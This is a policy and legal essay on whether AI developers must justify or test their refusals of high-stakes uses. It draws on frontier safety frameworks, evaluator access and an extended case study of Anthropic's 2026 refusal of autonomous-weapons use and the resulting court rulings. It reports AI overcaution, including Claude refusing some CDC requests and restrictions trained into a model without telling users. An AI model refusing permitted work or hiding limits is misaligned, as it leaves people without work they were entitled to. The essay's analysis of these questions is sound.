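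A patient hurt by the developer's refusal would usually lose a lawsuit, because American common law imposes no general duty to help a stranger, however easy the help would be. Exceptions include cases where the defendant created the danger, has a special relationship with the victim, or began to help and then stopped carelessly. The last exception might apply to a developer that approved unsupervised triage and then cut off access overnight, when the hospital no longer had enough nurses on shift. A developer that refused from the start fits none of these exceptions.

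Courts have been reluctant to make companies supply even people who already depend on them. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), patients with Parkinson's disease asked for more of an experimental drug after Amgen stopped the trial in which they had received it. A federal appeals court upheld a decision not to order Amgen to provide the drug while the case went on. The patients based their claims mainly on contract and alleged promises, so the case isn't a direct ruling on negligence. But they had a much closer connection to the company than anyone in the hospital's waiting room does.

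*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 case in which an American court held that a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugs had none. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost. A shadow trial also costs little compared with the lives it might save, and it would be no defence that other developers don't run them. But the case gives little support for requiring a trial from a developer that refuses a use, because the duty to have a radio arose only once the tug's owner had accepted the job.

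The proposals to extend liability don't close this gap. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry weight in court because judges ask what reasonable practice is. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a plaintiff reach a jury by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. He would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries. Neither proposal is settled law, and both concern harm caused by models rather than a developer's refusal to provide them.

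Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it can account for a model's benefits to third parties. Stricter liability might lead developers to hold back useful functions. In court, however, a developer can cite those benefits to defend releasing a model, but they don't give patients a claim if it decides not to release the model.

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A trial of a triage model, for example, might produce documents that a plaintiff could later use, while a developer that refuses the use without testing creates no such evidence and owes no damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

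European liability law does not help the hospital either. The Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Kierans and colleagues quote the proposal's definition of a duty of care as a standard of conduct for avoiding damage. A revised directive on product liability, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, but a claimant must still show that a product was defective and caused harm.

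### What companies do when a test is inconclusive

Company safety frameworks deal more directly with inconclusive tests, though only for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy used to require stricter safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed that threshold. The company said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so.

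In one of the tests behind that decision, participants tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, though the trial was small and the margins of error were wide. The model clearly helped, but the test was inconclusive about whether it helped enough to make a real attack much more likely.

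Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't meet the required safeguards. It said this was partly because the science of evaluation was too undeveloped to give clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and a more powerful model is usually available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic also cited slow government action and said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone.

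This experience counts against an unlimited duty to assess, because a developer can pay for a serious study and still not get an answer. But the laboratory trial was meant to establish an upper limit, which is the harder problem because nobody can count the attacks a model might make possible, whereas a hospital can count missed emergencies.

Under the February version of its safety framework, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a discussion when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant extra risks. An inconclusive result can now lead to a low-confidence finding. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

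*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, an essay on GreaterWrong, points out that Anthropic's policy doesn't define public deployment and sets no deadline for deciding whether an internal model is risky enough for the rule to apply. If the requirement takes effect only once the company has decided, uncertain results can delay the risk discussion. Anthropic's staff had Mythos from February 24, and some outside partners had it for weeks, before the company published its discussion on April 7. The essay concludes that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment, but finds it unclear whether the company broke the rule on internal models.

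Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The company has since introduced safety cases, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026. An inconclusive test does little to support a safety case, and without enough other evidence, the model should stay at its current stage, whether that is research or staff use.

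The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds somewhat below the abilities that most worry the company. A model that reaches a threshold may not have the dangerous ability, but the alert gives the company time to test further or prepare safeguards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
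| Default if a test is inconclusive | Judge the overall risk and state the confidence | No move to the next stage without an adequate safety case | Treat an alert as a reason to test further or add safeguards |
| What it writes down | Risk reports and system cards | Capability and safeguard reports, safety cases | Safety cases and model reports |
| When it looks again | Every 3 to 6 months, and at major releases | Before staff use and before release | At regular evaluations |

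All three companies leave the decision to their own people. The frameworks have no procedure for a customer whose use the company has refused. Their tests are meant to detect whether a model is too capable of something dangerous, so they don't cover a hospital's concern that a model isn't capable enough at triage.

### Releasing a model as if the worse were true

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 and OpenAI's two months later show that a developer with an inconclusive test can release the model with the safeguards it would need if the dangerous ability were real, instead of refusing or releasing it as normal. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an accepted practice. If a model seems able to remove an important obstacle to a severe harm, a developer may add "precautionary safeguards" or test further. The developer may also argue that a new model is acceptable because it performs like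 an older one and will have the same protections.

A short calculation shows why this can work without a better test. Let q be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, B the benefit of releasing it, and L the expected loss from misuse if the ability is real and nothing restrains it. Suppose safeguards cost k, including the harmless requests they block, and let through a fraction r of the misuse. Refusing is worth 0, releasing without safeguards is worth B − qL, and releasing with them is worth

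B − k − qrL.

With invented values of 10 for B, 100 for L and 0.5 for q, an unprotected release is worth −40. If safeguards subtract 1 from the release's value and let through 5% of the misuse, a protected release is worth 10 − 1 − 2.5 = 6.5. It is still worth 4 if the model certainly has the ability, so in this example a protected release is better than refusing whatever the value of q.

The developer does need to know r. If the safeguards let through 20% of the misuse, the protected release is worth −1 when q is 0.5 and −11 when q is 1. The developer therefore has to test the safeguards instead of the model. This is often easier, because people can attack a filter and count how often they get through, but a filter that nobody has seriously attacked is also unvalidated.

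The calculation assumes that a safeguard can separate misuse from ordinary use. A filter can block requests for help with a pathogen and leave nearly everyone else with the full benefit of the model. In triage, the danger is that the model answers a patient's ordinary question incorrectly. A filter can't prevent this by looking for suspicious requests, and a system that could reliably identify the wrong answers would itself be good at triage.

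This third course is therefore mostly unavailable when the doubt is about competence. If the model might be bad at triage, the safeguard would be a nurse who checks each decision, so the hospital would not get the unsupervised system it asked for. The developer can still offer part of the benefit, for example by letting the model move patients up the queue but never down.

Precautionary safeguards can also fail to prevent misuse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Sometimes the necessary safeguard doesn't exist, as Anthropic feared would happen at the higher levels of its old policy. A developer that can't rule out the dangerous ability must then choose again between refusal and a release it can't protect.

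### Giving outside evaluators access

If the developer won't test its model for triage, others can do so only with the access it gives them. Outside evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities have the same problem. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the term more precise.

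| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and read its outputs, with minimal information about it | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | They can also see some of its internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | They can examine all of its internal workings and train it further, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a deployment decision that depends on the results |

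Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities. They also expect evaluators to be less likely to overstate a model's danger if they have more time to repeat and correct their tests. The second benefit matters for refusals because overstating the danger can keep a useful model from people.

Evaluators with wider access might leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer's staff would have to supervise their work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, secure rooms for reading documents and a single coordinator for each evaluation. But some of the privacy tools they discuss are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

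The hospital wouldn't need most of what AL3 offers. It wants to know how the model would perform for its patients, not what an attacker could extract, so it could rely mostly on ordinary questions and answers. It would also need to know about recorded failures and whether any hidden restriction affects medical answers.

Enough time with the model would be harder to get. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluation groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest time category in their scheme starts at 20 working days. They recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. The hospital would need this too, because a shadow trial of 3,000 emergencies takes 300 days. If the developer retired the model on day 150, the hospital would have only half the data and could no longer use the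 model.

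## A test case: Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, mainly arguing that no current model was reliable enough. This is probably the best-known case of a developer refusing a high-stakes use that it had not tested. The customer, the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War), could retaliate in ways that a hospital can't.

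### From the contract to the blacklisting

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military was already using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

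That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meanwhile exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

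Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. Hegseth might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies prioritise orders needed for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

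Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation is dated March 3. Anthropic received notice of it on March 4, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

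Amodei and Judge Lin both pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. The Pentagon chose the designation, so no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act can make a developer drop a restriction. Forcing Anthropic to comply would have ended the refusal without producing any evidence that Claude could do the job.

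### One restriction about reliability and one about principle

Anthropic defended its two restrictions differently. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A more capable model would only make this worse, so no capability test could answer the objection. (Amodei also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. That is a point about reliability, but a secondary one.)

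He is much more open to autonomous weapons. He considers partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and thinks that fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, may prove critical too. But he writes that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet. Passing a trustworthy test would answer his objection about reliability but would not address the lack of oversight and guardrails.

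On this account, Anthropic's refusal is temporary for weapons but lasts as long as the law stays as it is for surveillance. Anthropic's other statements make this distinction less clear. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism, and Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. One can fear autonomous weapons *because* they might work, since a ruler who has them needs fewer soldiers willing to obey. If Anthropic would keep the restriction for that reason even after Claude passed a capability test, it ought to say so before anyone spends years on testing.

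### Untested or unreliable

In its complaint of March 9, Anthropic said that it had never tested Claude for these uses and lacked confidence that Claude would be reliable in them. This is a more modest claim than Amodei's "not reliable enough" in February, because it means only that the model is unproven, not that it falls short.

Judge Lin records a third version, in which Amodei told the Pentagon by email that, based on Claude's training and testing, Anthropic did not believe it was safe for these uses. This is consistent with the complaint if he meant testing in general. Anthropic knows a good deal about how its models go wrong, and in an email of January 15 he based the proposed limits on their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Language models sometimes misjudge a situation or pursue something other than what their developers intended, and these risks grow when nobody is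 supervising.

That is reasonable evidence for doubting a system whose mistakes would kill people, but it is indirect, like inferring that a model would be bad at triage from its results with simulated patients. Amodei's statement doesn't give an error rate for Claude at any military task, or a rate that Anthropic would accept. The claim also concerns the models of February 2026. Anthropic has released more capable ones since, and a refusal based on reliability needs to be reconsidered after each such release.

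### What the offer of joint research amounts to

According to Amodei, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, and the Pentagon did not accept. Improving reliability requires measuring it, so a serious programme would have included tests. The offer, which the developer in the hospital example has not matched, also suggests that Anthropic wanted evidence that could lead it to end its refusal.

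The offer would still only partly satisfy a duty to assess, because research on better systems could continue for years without establishing whether the current Claude could do a particular job. A fuller offer would have named a weapon and a task, proposed a standard and a first test, and specified what result would lead Anthropic to lift the restriction. Amodei's public statement includes none of these details, though the private offer may have included some.

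The Pentagon's request was for all lawful uses, which made a fuller offer difficult because no single assessment could cover them all. Steering a drone through a minefield at sea and picking out armed men in a crowded market are very different tasks, and a good result on one is weak evidence of ability at the other. Anthropic couldn't have assessed the request as worded, but it could have asked the Pentagon to narrow it.

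The Pentagon was better placed than the hospital to run the tests. Judge Lin cites undisputed evidence that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before deployment. They give it prompts that imitate real applications and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. The Pentagon therefore already had the model and a testing routine. It also had the weapons, firing ranges and recordings of past missions.

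The contract's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might have made officials hesitate to test Claude for that use. But a simulation kills nobody, and Anthropic could have added a sentence to the contract confirming that simulated tests were allowed.

Anthropic could also have started testing on its own, using simulated missions or public footage. This would have required few resources, like testing the triage model on past records. The worry that testing can create a dangerous ability is a fair reason not to train a model to identify targets, but Anthropic could run an ordinary Claude model through a simulation without that training.

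### How hard the test would be

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the second major ruling in the dispute, usefully defines the task as Claude identifying an object as a military target, determining that the criteria for an attack are satisfied, and launching the strike. Even a very low error rate in identifying targets can be unacceptable, because most of the objects a weapon's sensors detect are not targets.

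Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone examines 10,000 objects a day, of which 10 are military targets. Its model recognises 95% of the targets and mistakes 1 in 1,000 of the other objects for targets. On an average day, the model correctly marks 9.5 targets and wrongly marks about 10 other objects. It classifies 99.9% of the objects correctly, but if the drone struck everything the model marked, more than half of the strikes would hit the wrong object.

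For fewer than 1% of its strikes to be wrong, the model could mistake no more than about 1 in 104,000 non-targets for a target. By the formula for a run without errors, showing this with 95% confidence requires testing the model on about 312,000 non-targets without a mistake. The drone would see that many in a month, but repeated views of the same street are not independent trials, and an enemy who discovers what causes the model's errors will make sure it sees more of it.

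Testers would also struggle to establish the correct answers. A hospital can check whether a patient it told to wait became seriously ill, but an army may never learn who was in a vehicle it struck. Scoring the model by its agreement with human operators has the same weakness as scoring a triage model by its agreement with nurses.

These difficulties give Anthropic's refusal some support because they make it quite likely that no validated test existed. They are less serious for some weapons. A system that attacks only vessels inside a declared exclusion zone encounters fewer innocent objects than one that patrols a city, and testers can more easily define what counts as a mistake.

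### What the military already has to test

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, already puts much of this burden on the military. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

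Under the directive, the military must verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, the military must test it again.

The Pentagon can argue from this that Anthropic's restriction was unnecessary, because no weapon running on an untested Claude would pass these reviews. Anthropic can reply that, if so, the restriction denied the Pentagon nothing it could properly have used yet. Neither argument is conclusive, because the directive is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive also gives a supplier no right to see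 the results.

A contract could have permitted Claude in a given weapon once that weapon had passed the directive's reviews and Anthropic had seen how its model performed. The Pentagon would still have decided whether to use the weapon in combat, and Anthropic would have had the evidence it said was missing. Anthropic might have wanted more, given Amodei's view that adequate guardrails don't exist.

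### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly, and legislators and courts determine what it may lawfully do, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Amodei accepts that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

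This argument is strong against letting a supplier veto a policy it dislikes, but weaker against a supplier's warning about its own product. A helicopter maker that won't certify its aircraft above a certain altitude isn't making defence policy, and a law permitting higher flights wouldn't make the helicopter capable of them. But if the maker has never flown it that high, the air force may reasonably ask for a test flight.

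The Pentagon also considered case-by-case permission unworkable. In a declaration to the court, Michael described a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander could accept that in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit also sympathized with Hegseth's wish to avoid what it called "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But reviewing a weapon before fielding it is much more practical than calling the company during a battle, and Directive 3000.09 already requires such reviews.

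Finally, the Pentagon argued that restrictions make a tool unpredictable. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A more sensitive episode followed the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which made him wonder whether the company might cause its software to stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use.

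Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore meant different things by "reliable". Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to attack the right one. The contractual ban couldn't cause a refusal, because Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. But Anthropic might train the same restriction into the next version, perhaps without announcing it. That worry has some basis, since Anthropic once limited Claude Fable 5's help with AI research without telling users. The best way to check for either failure is to test each version in the job the military wants it to do.

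### Whether the restriction was too narrow

A critic could also complain that Anthropic refused too little. The weapons restriction applies only when no human is involved in selecting and attacking targets. Amodei lists operational planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude, and he supports partially autonomous weapons. If Claude proposed 100 targets and an officer had one minute to review each, the officer might approve nearly all of them, much as clinicians in the Kenyan study often followed a model's harmful advice.

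The argument from reliability also applies when a human reviews the system's output. The reviewer will catch some mistakes, so a developer can reasonably require weaker evidence than for a weapon that acts alone. But a developer that refuses one use for lack of evidence should be able to say what evidence supports the nearby uses it permits. Amodei's statement mentions only that Claude is widely deployed for those uses.

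The surveillance restriction is narrow in a different way, because it protects only Americans. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Someone who thinks mass surveillance violates a basic liberty will ask why foreigners don't have that liberty. Anthropic could answer that a government's power over its own citizens is a special danger to democracy. Testing wouldn't help settle that disagreement.

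### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In the other case, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the statute assigned to it. In a passage quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. It ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25.

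| | California ruling, August 27 | D.C. Circuit ruling, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent required | Yes | No |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Notice only after the decision | Violated due process | Acceptable, given the urgency and a later chance to respond |
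| Less drastic measures | No sign that the Pentagon had considered them | The Pentagon could prefer a clean break |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and found that openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum that relied heavily on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The wrong official had also written the risk assessment. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Anthropic lost only a claim about the separation of powers and some claims against particular agencies. The ruling leaves the Pentagon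 free to choose another supplier.

Section 4713 is broader, covering the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing such a risk in Claude, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it and some of these had already stopped government users' tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on the company's actions, whatever its motives. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

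Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Neither court required proof that Claude was unreliable. Judge Lin recorded the claim as something Anthropic believed and had told the Pentagon, and didn't need to decide whether it was true because the case was about the government's response. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute, a supplier's reasons for a restriction don't matter, so a restriction backed by failed tests creates the same legal risk as one backed by no tests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's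 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the court as concerned about unreliability, but in the sense that Claude might refuse a task during an operation.

The two rulings can coexist. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a permanent injunction still blocks the broader designation at issue in the California case and the related orders to other agencies. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it.

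Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

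### What each duty would have required

If a developer owes no justification for refusing, Anthropic could have declined without giving reasons. Both sides accept part of this view. Thayer grants that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) grants that the Pentagon may choose its contractors. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the refusal did not leave the military without an advanced model.

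Anthropic met most of a duty to give reasons. It explained its restrictions privately for months and then publicly, and it gave a different reason for each restriction. To meet the duty in full, it would have had to say in February that it had never tested Claude for use in weapons, describe the indirect evidence behind its doubts, and state what result would change its mind.

But explaining itself in public may have seriously harmed Anthropic. On Judge Lin's reading of the record, the Pentagon punished the company for airing its reasons, and might well have made a quiet deal with it otherwise. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive. Even so, a developer's lawyers could now sensibly advise it to refuse quietly and explain as little as possible. A legal duty to give reasons would therefore have to protect developers that give them honestly.

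A duty to assess would have required Anthropic to attempt a test before February 26. It had known since the autumn that the Pentagon wanted the restriction removed, which left enough time for simulations but probably not for a full trial. It could have proposed one narrow use, agreed with the Pentagon on an acceptable error rate, and tested Claude on simulated and recorded missions. If the results were good, a shadow trial on live missions could have followed. Anthropic could have kept the restriction in force throughout.

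Anthropic's offer of joint research was a good-faith start on this, but after the Pentagon did not take it up, Anthropic could hardly have gone beyond the simulations on its own. The complaint suggests that Anthropic ran no simulations, and if so, it fell short there. The Pentagon would have had to name a weapon, provide recordings and share the results. Anthropic already held a Top Secret facility clearance, so secrecy alone need not have kept its staff from seeing them.
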